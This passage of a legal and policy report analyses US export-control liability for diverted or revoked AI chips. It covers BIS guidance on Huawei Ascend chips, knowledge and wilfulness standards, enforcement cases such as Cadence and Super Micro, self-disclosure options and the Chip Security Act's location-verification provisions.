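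BIS took the same approach in its May 2025 guidance on Chinese-designed AI chips, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. BIS presumes that chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D fall under the prohibition. The presumption extends to any chip above the same performance threshold from a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

BIS reasons that such chips were likely designed with American software, or made on equipment derived from American technology, which brings them under the EAR even though they are foreign products. The designer therefore probably needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS concludes that there is "a high probability" that a licence was required and that, unless somebody obtained one, the chips likely involve a violation.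 The EAR uses similar wording to define knowledge. Before using or trading such a chip, a company should confirm with its supplier that authorization exists for both transfers.

BIS's first public statement was blunter than its guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. China complained that this undermined trade talks in Geneva, and The Japan Times reported the following week that the Commerce Department had changed the statement to refer to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The guidance is similarly cautious, warning that use "may implicate" General Prohibition Ten and "could result" in penalties. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* reads the guidance as a presumption that dealing in these chips violates that prohibition. Although the announcement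 changed, BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the presumption.

According to Lichtenbaum, officials have gone further in conversations with industry groups. They said that a company would face enforcement if it supplied any item for a third party to build into a server with one of these chips, and that updating software that supports the chip counts as servicing it. Under this reading, it would be risky to sell a power supply for a server containing one smuggled H100. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for the officials' position unclear, since the supplier of another component is arguably not using or servicing the chip.

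The guidance explicitly exempts companies that obtain a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing. It is less certain how much force the guidance has in practice. BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. In September 2026, TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* relayed a report that Malaysia's government was seriously considering the 910C for a national project worth about $494 million, though no contract had been signed.

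The guidance shows that BIS is willing to treat use alone as a likely violation. But it is a weak precedent for revoked chips. They are harder to recognise, and most H100s are legal, whereas BIS suspects every Ascend chip because of how it is made. To presume a violation for a particular H100, BIS would need evidence about that chip's movements, as it had for each aircraft.

### Liability without fault, with knowledge and with intent

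Some parties can be liable without knowing anything was wrong. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for an export violation without proving knowledge. The older statute in that case required knowledge or wilfulness only for criminal penalties. ECRA also requires wilfulness only in criminal cases, and the usual view is that the ruling still applies.

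This matters most to whoever ships the chip. BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia, unless the chips are for a company with an American headquarters or parent. If a reseller sends H100s to Kuala Lumpur without a licence because it wrongly thinks the customer is American-owned, it has broken the rule. An honest mistake may reduce the penalty or persuade BIS to drop the matter, but it is not a complete defence. Nor is a check showing that the chip has not been revoked, because the violation is the new shipment, regardless of the chip's history.

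General Prohibition Ten differs because it requires knowledge. A Malaysian warehouse that stores those H100s is liable under it only if BIS proves that the warehouse knew the licence was missing. In an administrative case, BIS must show that the warehouse more likely than not knew. BIS can rely on the warehouse's awareness of a high probability that the licence was missing, which is easier to prove than certainty.

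The leading case on deliberate ignorance is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer copied a competitor's fryer and asked a lawyer to look for conflicting patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The equivalent in the chip trade would be a dealer who pays an outside firm to verify a suspicious lot but withholds the serial numbers.

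The EAR's definition of knowledge appears to be a little broader. A dealer who strongly suspects that chips are smuggled but takes no deliberate steps to avoid finding out is not wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*, but may already have knowledge under the EAR, where avoidance is only one way of proving awareness. Prosecutors might try to use the broader definition in a criminal case, but they would also have to prove wilfulness, which is a stricter requirement.

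In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court explained what wilfulness usually means. Sillasse Bryan had other people buy pistols in Ohio and resold them in Brooklyn without a dealer's licence. There was evidence that he knew he was breaking the law, but none that he knew of the federal licensing requirement. The Court upheld his conviction because knowing his conduct was unlawful was enough. Defendants have argued that export and sanctions rules are too technical for this standard, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), a case about sanctions on Iran.

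A prosecutor would therefore not need to prove that a chip dealer had read General Prohibition Ten. A result of "revoked: diverted" would help to show that the dealer knew where the chips had been, but it is much weaker evidence that the dealer knew selling them was illegal. Compliance training, a warning from a lawyer or an attempt to hide the sale might help to show that. The prosecutor would have to prove both kinds of knowledge beyond reasonable doubt.

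ECRA sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The January 2025 adjustment raised the fixed amount to $374,474. If a dealer knowingly sold 64 smuggled servers for $200,000 each in one transaction, the sale would total $12.8 million and the maximum civil penalty would be $25.6 million. The maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

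The government can also seize the chips, and BIS can issue an order that bars a company from dealing in American technology. Such an order could hurt a business that sells or rents out NVIDIA servers more than the fine would.

BIS's penalty guidance gives companies more reason to check for revocation than the liability rules alone do. Under its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, BIS asks whether a company should have known about a problem "based on all readily available information and with the exercise of reasonable due diligence". A free public register would surely be readily available. BIS states that its aggravating factors do not change the definition of knowledge, so skipping the check would not prove that the company knew. But if the company had committed a violation that does not require knowledge, such as an unlicensed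 shipment, BIS could treat the skipped check as a reason to seek a larger penalty.

### Who is exposed, and for what

The table applies these rules to the main parties in the supply chain. The acts it lists come from the regulations, but how they would apply to a revoked chip is largely inference, because no known case involves one.

| Party | Acts most likely to cause liability | What BIS must show in a civil case | Main uncertainty |
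| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Exporting; updating firmware; warranty work | No fault for its own unlicensed exports; knowledge for servicing a diverted chip | Whether a public driver download is a service to a particular chip |
| Distributor | Selling, storing, forwarding | No fault if it ships without a required licence; otherwise knowledge | What it can know about servers in sealed boxes |
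| Reseller | Negotiating, buying, selling | No fault for its own unlicensed reexports; knowledge for dealing in a diverted chip | How suspicious missing papers are |
| Cloud operator | Using, storing | Knowledge of the violation | Whether an unread log entry gives it knowledge |
| Tenant | Using | Knowledge of the violation | Whether renting computing time is "use" of the chip |
| Lender | Financing; selling repossessed chips | Knowledge of the violation | Whether keeping an existing loan is "financing" |
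| Repairer | Servicing | Knowledge of the violation | Whether work on the rest of the server counts |

A designer that also runs the revocation service could create evidence against itself. If NVIDIA revoked a chip for diversion, it would create a record that it knew the chip was probably in the wrong hands. If it later replaced a failed part in the server containing that chip, the repair would look like a knowing violation. A designer therefore has some reason to revoke cautiously or to leave revocation to BIS. It also has reason to connect the revocation system to the repair desk, so that repair staff don't service chips the company has revoked.

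A cloud operator could be liable both for running a smuggled chip and for renting it out, though BIS says it generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction when it settles early. If the operator's gain from running the chip does not appear on any hardware invoice, BIS's settlement guidance allows the agency to consider the chip's market value or the economic benefit to the operator.

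The tenant's position is less clear. In ordinary English, a company that trains a model on a rented H100 is using the H100. The EAR define "use" more narrowly, to cover things like installation, maintenance and repair, but that definition seems not to apply in General Prohibition Ten, where the word appears without the quotation marks the EAR put around defined terms. A tenant would argue that it buys a service and that the operator uses the chip. Most tenants would not need this argument, because they cannot see the serial numbers and do not know where the hardware came from. A tenant whose attestation report came back "revoked: diverted" would need it, because it would know about the diversion.

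Chips can serve as collateral for loans, so lenders may also be liable. A bank that knowingly finances the purchase of smuggled servers is plainly at risk. It is less clear what a bank may do if it learns of the smuggling two years into the loan. Accepting repayments might not count as financing, but extending new credit for the same servers probably would. Seizing and selling the servers after a default would certainly involve a forbidden act, so the bank would need BIS's permission first.

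### Proving what a company knew

Courts, like BIS, generally attribute to a company what its employees learn at work. Some courts also combine facts that different employees knew separately, an approach the First Circuit accepted in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). This approach remains controversial, especially as proof of criminal intent. If a technician saw that a chip was revoked and a salesperson knew that the supplier had an office in Shenzhen, their combined knowledge could point to a high probability of a violation, even if neither had recognised it alone.

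When BIS sets a penalty, its guidance is to focus on managers in the business unit concerned and on senior officers, and to consider whether any ignorance among senior officers resulted from disregard for compliance. BIS also considers whether the company arranged its business to avoid knowing, or had legitimate reasons for an arrangement that happened to have that effect. For example, a cloud operator would have to explain why it sent revocation alerts to an unattended mailbox.

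The clearest recent example of a knowing sale involves chip-design software. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. It admitted selling design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its work on supercomputers. The sales went through a customer with a different name, but employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was and hid this from the company's export-compliance staff. One sales manager told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

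Cadence admitted these facts in its settlement, so the case is stronger evidence than an indictment. The compliance department's ignorance did not protect the company from liability. The same reasoning would apply to a server dealer whose sales team knew about a revocation and hid it from the people who approved shipments. But Cadence's employees knew the customer's true identity, so the case does not settle how much suspicion is enough for liability.

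The claims in the Super Micro case are still allegations. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and the two other men mentioned earlier. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The charges include conspiracy to violate ECRA. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

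If prosecutors can prove that the men set up replica servers to fool inspectors, they will have little difficulty showing knowledge or wilfulness, because people who believe a shipment is legal have no reason to build decoys. A dealer who sees that a chip has been revoked and sells it anyway would leave much less evidence of intent, and BIS might well pursue such a case as a civil matter.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is at an earlier stage. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company, which had bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA's chips, was helping Chinese customers evade export controls. Neither the reports nor the investigation establishes that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, promised at its hearing on 3 December 2026 to find out "who knew what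 and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

In his written statement, Huang told the committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He also said he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them there. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that Huang did not have positive knowledge of diversion. But it does not settle whether he was aware of a high probability of diversion, which also counts as knowledge under the EAR. A seller can believe, on balance, that a customer is honest while knowing facts that make diversion quite likely. The regulations do not give a percentage for "high", so it is hard to say how likely diversion must be before such a seller has knowledge of it.

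The statement also does not establish what other people at NVIDIA knew. What the company knew does not depend only on what its chief executive knew, and Huang described teams whose job is to look for red flags. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. He wrote that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information. For General Prohibition Ten, the relevant question would be whether anyone at Megaspeed gave NVIDIA information about diversion. His statement does not address that directly, though nothing in it suggests that anyone did.

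Huang's denial is about what he believed in the past, and he acknowledged that recent media reports had raised further questions about Megaspeed. News reports don't prove a violation, but NVIDIA now has more information than it had at the time of the sales. If its continuing investigation finds that particular servers went to China, the company will have to stop servicing them or ask BIS for permission, even if every original sale was lawful. NVIDIA has also deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. If such tools work well, it will be harder for the company to say that it didn't know.

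### What an honest holder can do

A company that discovers it holds an illegally exported chip may not use, sell, store or throw away the chip. Switching off the server ends the use but not the storage, and the rules contain no grace period for a company that has just found out. BIS seems unlikely to punish a company for keeping the chip in a locked room while it asks what to do, but the company should ask quickly.

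Under section 764.5(g), a company that may have broken the rules itself can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement and ask for permission to keep dealing in the chip. Anyone else, including an innocent buyer, can notify the office that a violation has occurred and make the same request without a self-disclosure.

The request goes to a different part of BIS, the Office of Exporter Services, with a copy to a second address. It must describe the violation, the items and their value, the parties, and exactly what the applicant wants to do. For example, the applicant might want to keep running a used server at the same site for three years, or ship it back to the seller. If BIS agrees, those future activities are no longer violations. Permission does not excuse past conduct, and moving the chip to another country may still need its own licence. The section sets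 no deadline for BIS to reply, which is a serious drawback for a data centre with idle machines.

Returning the chip to the United States is simpler, because the holder only has to notify the Director of Export Enforcement. Once the chip is back, later dealings that comply with the ordinary rules need no further permission under this section. This is the only route in the section that clears the chip itself, but it may be expensive for a buyer in Malaysia, who would also have to recover the purchase price from the seller.

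Self-disclosure normally reduces the penalty for a company's own violation, but a company that discloses after the chip is revoked might not qualify. To qualify, it must tell BIS before any US agency has learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. If BIS revoked the chip after investigating the shipment, a buyer who looked up the chip and then disclosed its purchase might be too late. That buyer could still notify BIS and ask for permission. A company that bought the chip in good faith may have no violation of its own to disclose.

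There is no general duty to report someone else's violation. BIS invites reports, but Part 764 expressly excludes them from its compulsory reporting requirements. A dealer who finds that a lot is smuggled can therefore turn it down and tell nobody. But if a company discovers its own significant violation, BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose it as an aggravating factor. BIS may refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution even if the company does disclose the violation.

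BIS does grant permission when doing so serves the purpose of the controls. In March 2022, it removed 12 aircraft from its list. Their owners or operators had come forward after the first list appeared, and BIS authorised the flights out of Russia to keep the planes from the Russian government. By analogy, it would probably approve a request to move smuggled chips out of China but reject one to keep running them in Shenzhen.

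For Libya, BIS went further and created a standing procedure for later holders to use illegally exported equipment legally. When the United States lifted its comprehensive embargo in April 2004, the country still had American equipment that people had imported illegally. Section 764.7 lets others use and service the less sensitive items without a licence if, within 90 days of first dealing with an item, they report what they know about how it arrived. More sensitive items still need a licence. Anyone who took part in the original illegal export has to use the self-disclosure procedure instead. BIS has no comparable scheme for AI chips, so the buyer of a smuggled H100 has to apply for permission case by case.

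## What would the Chip Security Act require, and of whom?

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of detecting whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. It is still a bill, and no known version would make a seller, cloud operator or buyer check whether a chip has been revoked. Its most relevant provision would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. With some changes, that record could become a register that dealers have to check.

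### How the bill has changed

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025. The official House record of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven other sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Huizenga then drafted another version, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

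| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
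| Reports to BIS | Compulsory for licence holders with credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule must require reports when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | The final rule may require such reports |
| Record of chips, locations and end users | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply information for the record | Licence holders | Also people who need no licence | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution and several other activities |

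For a revoked chip, the changes to reporting matter more than the longer deadline. Huizenga's first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* required a licence holder to tell BIS when it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had reached the wrong user. The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, instead requires a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern". In the June version, this means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

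The 2026 reporting trigger is broader than the 2025 bill's in one way and narrower in another. A chip that stopped responding could lead to a report under the 2026 texts, but not under the 2025 bill unless the licence holder learned something more. If a company in Kuala Lumpur illegally sold its licensed chips to another company in the same city, the 2025 bill would have covered the sale because the chips had a new user. The 2026 trigger probably would not, since the chips never left Malaysia. If Commerce used its discretion under the June text to leave reporting out of the final rule, neither case would create a duty to report under the Act.

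The 2025 bill would also have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June amendment omits this study, which is the closest any known version has come to giving a revocation a technical effect.

### Where the bill stands on 6 December 2026

Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act. Its most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had already drafted a similar amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to the previous year's NDAA, but the Act did not become law that time.

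The House approved its version of this year's NDAA, H.R. 8800, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). It is unclear whether that version contains Huizenga's amendment. In the Senate, the Act would be part of the manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senators in charge of the bill, according to a 15 July news item reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. But Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the Senate bill, because of its cost and the war with Iran. China's government objected to all three measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

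On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Bloomberg expected the compromise text within days. No final text appears to have come out by 6 December, and both chambers would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

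Some version will probably become law, but late changes are possible. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House backing, lobbied to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. It is also unknown how closely the compromise will follow the June amendment, the most recent version with a published text. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which would fit that text.

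### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The name suggests a component inside the chip, but the definition is much wider. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the end user has approval to keep the chips;
- periodic attestations, meaning a company's formal statements that it can account for all its chips;
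- timed replies to a trusted server, which the amendment calls "ping-based location verification";
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

These attestations are statements from a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, not the cryptographic reports that an H100 signs. Commerce must also be satisfied that the American companies keep continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia might qualify. If it sold its old servers to a local reseller, it would lose that control, and its attestations could not cover those servers.

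Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties. For example, it might accept attestations from the American cloud company but insist on timed replies from the reseller's customers. This flexibility was already under discussion in July 2025, when a draft on the U.S. House of Representatives amendments site listed on-site audits.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the operator may have time to move equipment before the inspectors arrive. The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest that some people would go to great lengths to pass an inspection they knew was coming.

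The requirement would apply to advanced accelerators and the computers that contain them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It would exclude ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It would take effect when somebody exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that reached Jakarta in 2024 and stayed with the same user would apparently need no security mechanism until its owner moved or sold it.

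If the president signed the defence bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until 29 July 2027 to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, until 27 September to propose regulations and until the end of 2027 to issue a final rule. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two more years in which it could require them. Rehman points out that these are maximum periods and Commerce could move faster.

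### How timed replies locate a chip

Location verification by timing works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip can be no farther away than the signal could travel in half that time. Light covers about 300,000 km per second, so a reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 500 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because a smuggler could use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

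Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's licensed site is in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 310 km away. Over a straight fibre, the reply would take at least 3.1 ms. Real cables are not straight and routers add delay, so a chip at its licensed site might take 8 ms to reply, which shows only that it is within 1,200 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and no reply from there could arrive in less than about 17 ms. The test can therefore rule out Shenzhen even over a fairly slow network.

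The time limit is much tighter near a border. The Chinese city of Nanning is about 330 km from Hanoi. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light, a server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than 2.2 ms to rule out Nanning, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Landmark servers on other sides of the site would help, since the chip has to be within every server's distance limit.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the landmark than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because the reply cannot arrive sooner than physics allows. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as harder to fake than GPS, though less precise.

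The reply has to come from the right chip, however, so the server sends a nonce for the chip to sign, as in a status check. If a decoy in Kuala Lumpur forwards the nonce to the real chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance makes the reply arrive later. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the decoy can sign the nonce itself and pass. In that case the location test depends on revocation, because the server will accept the decoy's signatures until the issuer revokes the stolen key.

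A late or missing reply proves little by itself, because the chip may be switched off, in a crate or behind a broken connection. The June amendment therefore directs Commerce to give people reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they have to report a failure. A revocation rule would need a similar grace period, or a network fault could immediately make a lawful data centre's chips unsaleable.

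### Would it work, and at what cost?

In a September 2026 report, CSET compared methods of location verification by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It concluded that a centralised system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach. It ranked timed replies above inventory-management tools, video inspections and sending chips back for examination. Timed replies also cost less than physical inspections and scale better.

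The researchers think such a system could operate at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But they find "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and that they think have received too little attention. They recommend letting each responsible company choose its own method during a testing period. BIS could then prescribe one method or continue to let companies choose. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

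The June amendment is compatible with most of this, but it does not guarantee the system that CSET prefers. Commerce could accept a company's attestation as sufficient, even one based on the company's own inventory software. CSET also recommends giving one body the job of knowing where each chip should be, which the amendment does not do.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has argued that the requirements may not be feasible. But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's original sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster has an obvious interest in saying so, and "doable" leaves open how reliable the tracking would be across hundreds of thousands of chips.

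NVIDIA's recent conduct supports Foster's account, though. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for government audits. Avellar and Grunewald also chose the mechanisms on their list partly because each could be ready in about a year, the period the June amendment allows. This makes it hard to argue that no form of tracking is feasible. A determined smuggler might still defeat a particular form, and on that question CSET's reservations seem more useful than the industry's general objection.

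Other critics worry about cybersecurity. A flaw in software that reports a chip's location could let attackers into a data centre. Foreign customers might also suspect that the software does more than measure delays. Supporters reply that it need not have access to what a chip is computing, and that operators already collect more revealing data, such as power consumption. The June amendment makes some concessions. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a product's cybersecurity, and Commerce would have to study the risk of new vulnerabilities before adding stronger mechanisms. That may not persuade foreign buyers, and CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

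The main argument for the bill is that BIS knows too little about where exported chips go. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the agency's resources are extremely constrained. Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Supporters also argue that tracking would let the United States export more chips, because it could trust more buyers. All the published versions of the bill ask Commerce whether it could relax some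 export controls for chips with the mechanisms.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version of the bill would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each.

The $12 million covers only the government's spending, not what companies would pay to install the mechanisms. CBO did not count companies' installation costs as a mandate on business, because exporters already need licences for advanced chips and are not entitled to a licence. It did count the duty to supply information, which would also apply to people who need no licence. CBO expects them to have the information readily available, and puts their costs below its $214 million annual threshold for private-sector mandates. The $12 million is consistent with CSET's "non-trivial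 cost", most of which could fall on companies.

### Who would have to act

The June amendment directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms for the products, but leaves the regulations to specify who must fit a mechanism to a chip. Commerce would have to ask for public comments on which "categories of persons" the requirement should cover.

The work would probably be split among several companies. NVIDIA is best placed to write the software that responds to a landmark server, since it controls the chip's firmware. The exporter would have to show that the mechanism was in place before shipping, and the data centre would have to keep it running or let auditors in. A company that only manufactures chips to another company's designs, as TSMC does for NVIDIA, would have no duties concerning mechanisms. Intel both designs and manufactures chips, so it would not be exempt for its own designs.

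A reseller abroad could have duties too, because the requirement covers reexports and in-country transfers. If a firm in Kuala Lumpur sold used accelerators to a neighbouring firm, the chips would need a working mechanism at the time of sale, and the seller could hardly know this without testing them. That test is the closest thing to a status check that the amendment is likely to produce. But a revoked chip might pass, because the test would only show whether the mechanism works. For example, a chip revoked because its key had leaked could still respond to every message on time.

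The 2025 bill would have let Commerce demand information only from licence holders. The June amendment would extend that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, exporting, guarding or overseeing a covered chip on its way to a foreign country, and to parties to a licensed transfer. Commerce could argue that this includes buyers, since they take part in a sale. Tenants who rent computing time and banks that lend against the hardware are less clearly included. People would have to provide information only when Commerce asked, so a dealer who learned that a chip was in the wrong country would not have to say so unless the final rule required reporting.

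Any breach of the section, or of regulations under it, would count as a violation of ECRA and carry that statute's civil and criminal penalties. A company that failed to supply information by honest mistake could presumably still face a civil penalty, as with other export violations that do not require knowledge. The 2025 bill has no clause making a breach a violation of ECRA.

The clause would also affect later buyers indirectly. Exporting a chip without a compulsory mechanism would be an export violation. Under General Prohibition Ten, a buyer who knew that the exporter had left out the mechanism could then be liable for buying or using the chip, even in the country named on its licence. This follows from reading the two texts together, and no court or agency appears to have considered it.

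### What the Act would not direct Commerce to do

Commerce would not have to require kill switches, which disable a chip, or geofencing, which stops it working outside a permitted area. The June amendment gives both as examples of mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions. Commerce also would not have to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The timed-reply system fits these limits. It can run in software or firmware, so an update could probably add it to chips already in service.

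The amendment does not require Commerce to impose such measures, but it does not clearly forbid them either. It provides that nothing in it may "be construed to direct" Commerce to impose them, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. If Commerce tried to require a kill switch, it would presumably have to rely on ECRA and would face the argument that Congress had declined to require one.

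The outcome depends on what revoking a chip does. A design that stops the chip computing when its permit lapses, like the one Rajaraman and colleagues propose, is very close to a kill switch. Recording the revocation in a register leaves the chip running and should not raise the same objection. Revoking an H100's certificate falls in between. If NVIDIA did this, the chip could still train models, but customers who require a valid certificate for confidential computing would refuse to use it. A designer could argue that this hinders the chip's functionality.

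The amendment also does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. A dealer in Ohio who sold another American company an H100 that had been smuggled abroad and then reimported would therefore have no duties under the Act. General Prohibition Ten would still apply if the dealer knew of the smuggling.

Commerce could also waive the requirements, though the conditions look hard to meet. It would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

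### A record that nobody has to consult

Under all three versions, Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips but doesn't have to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify an international treaty. The June amendment requires any record to include each product's location and current end user. It doesn't mention serial numbers, certificates, past owners or a revoked status, although Commerce would need some way to tell chips apart.

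Buyers and sellers would have no duty to consult the record and no right to see it. The amendment applies section 1761(h) of ECRA, which restricts the disclosure of information such as licence applications unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The restriction is reasonable, because a public list of every advanced chip's location and user would be valuable to competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. But it would also keep dealers from knowing what the record contains.

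Suppose the broker in Rotterdam is offered 512 used H100s from Dubai, but Commerce's record places those chips in a data centre in Johor, where the operator has reported that they stopped responding in March. BIS would have strong evidence of diversion, but the broker would not see it. The broker could write to BIS and ask, but the Act would not require the broker to do so or BIS to answer.

The record would also omit smuggled chips, such as those in servers that a smuggler buys through an American front company and ships out under a false description. If brokers could search the record, a missing entry for a chip in Dubai would look suspicious. For the first few years, though, it might only mean that the chip went abroad before the record began.

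Four changes to the June amendment would turn the record into a register that people must check:

1. Commerce "shall" keep the record, and must identify each chip by its serial number or certificate.
2. Each entry has a status, and a revocation states its ground, so that a diverted chip does not look the same as one with a leaked key.
3. Anyone offered a chip may look up its status without seeing its location or user, despite the confidentiality rule.
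4. Nobody may sell, transfer or start using a covered chip abroad without looking it up, or after the register shows that it has been revoked for diversion.

Only the fourth change creates a duty to check, but it would be unworkable without the others. The amendment would not need a new penalty clause, because any breach of the section would already count as an ECRA violation. A dealer who forgot to check could therefore be liable in a civil case without suspecting anything, which is much stricter than under General Prohibition Ten. To cover a sale between two companies in Ohio, Congress would also have to remove the limit on chips in the United States.

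Commerce might try to impose part of this duty by regulation. It can approve "various other mechanisms", and could define one that includes a status lookup at each sale. A challenger would argue that a mechanism has to show that nobody has diverted the chip, and that a certificate status of "good" does not show this. A lookup that also returned the result of the chip's latest location test would be easier to defend. Either way, the challenger might have trouble getting a court to hear the case, because the amendment also applies section 1762 of ECRA, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

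A searchable register would also need money and staff. The ten employees in CBO's estimate would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. CBO's list of their tasks does not include running a lookup service for chip dealers worldwide.

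## What must cloud operators and data centres check?

Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have required the operators of some data centres to identify their customers and their customers' owners. As far as is known, the rules do not require operators to check whether the chips in their own data centres have been revoked. NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign cloud companies comes closer to a check on the chips themselves, but it is a commercial term that the government cannot enforce as law.

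### How the remote-access rule works

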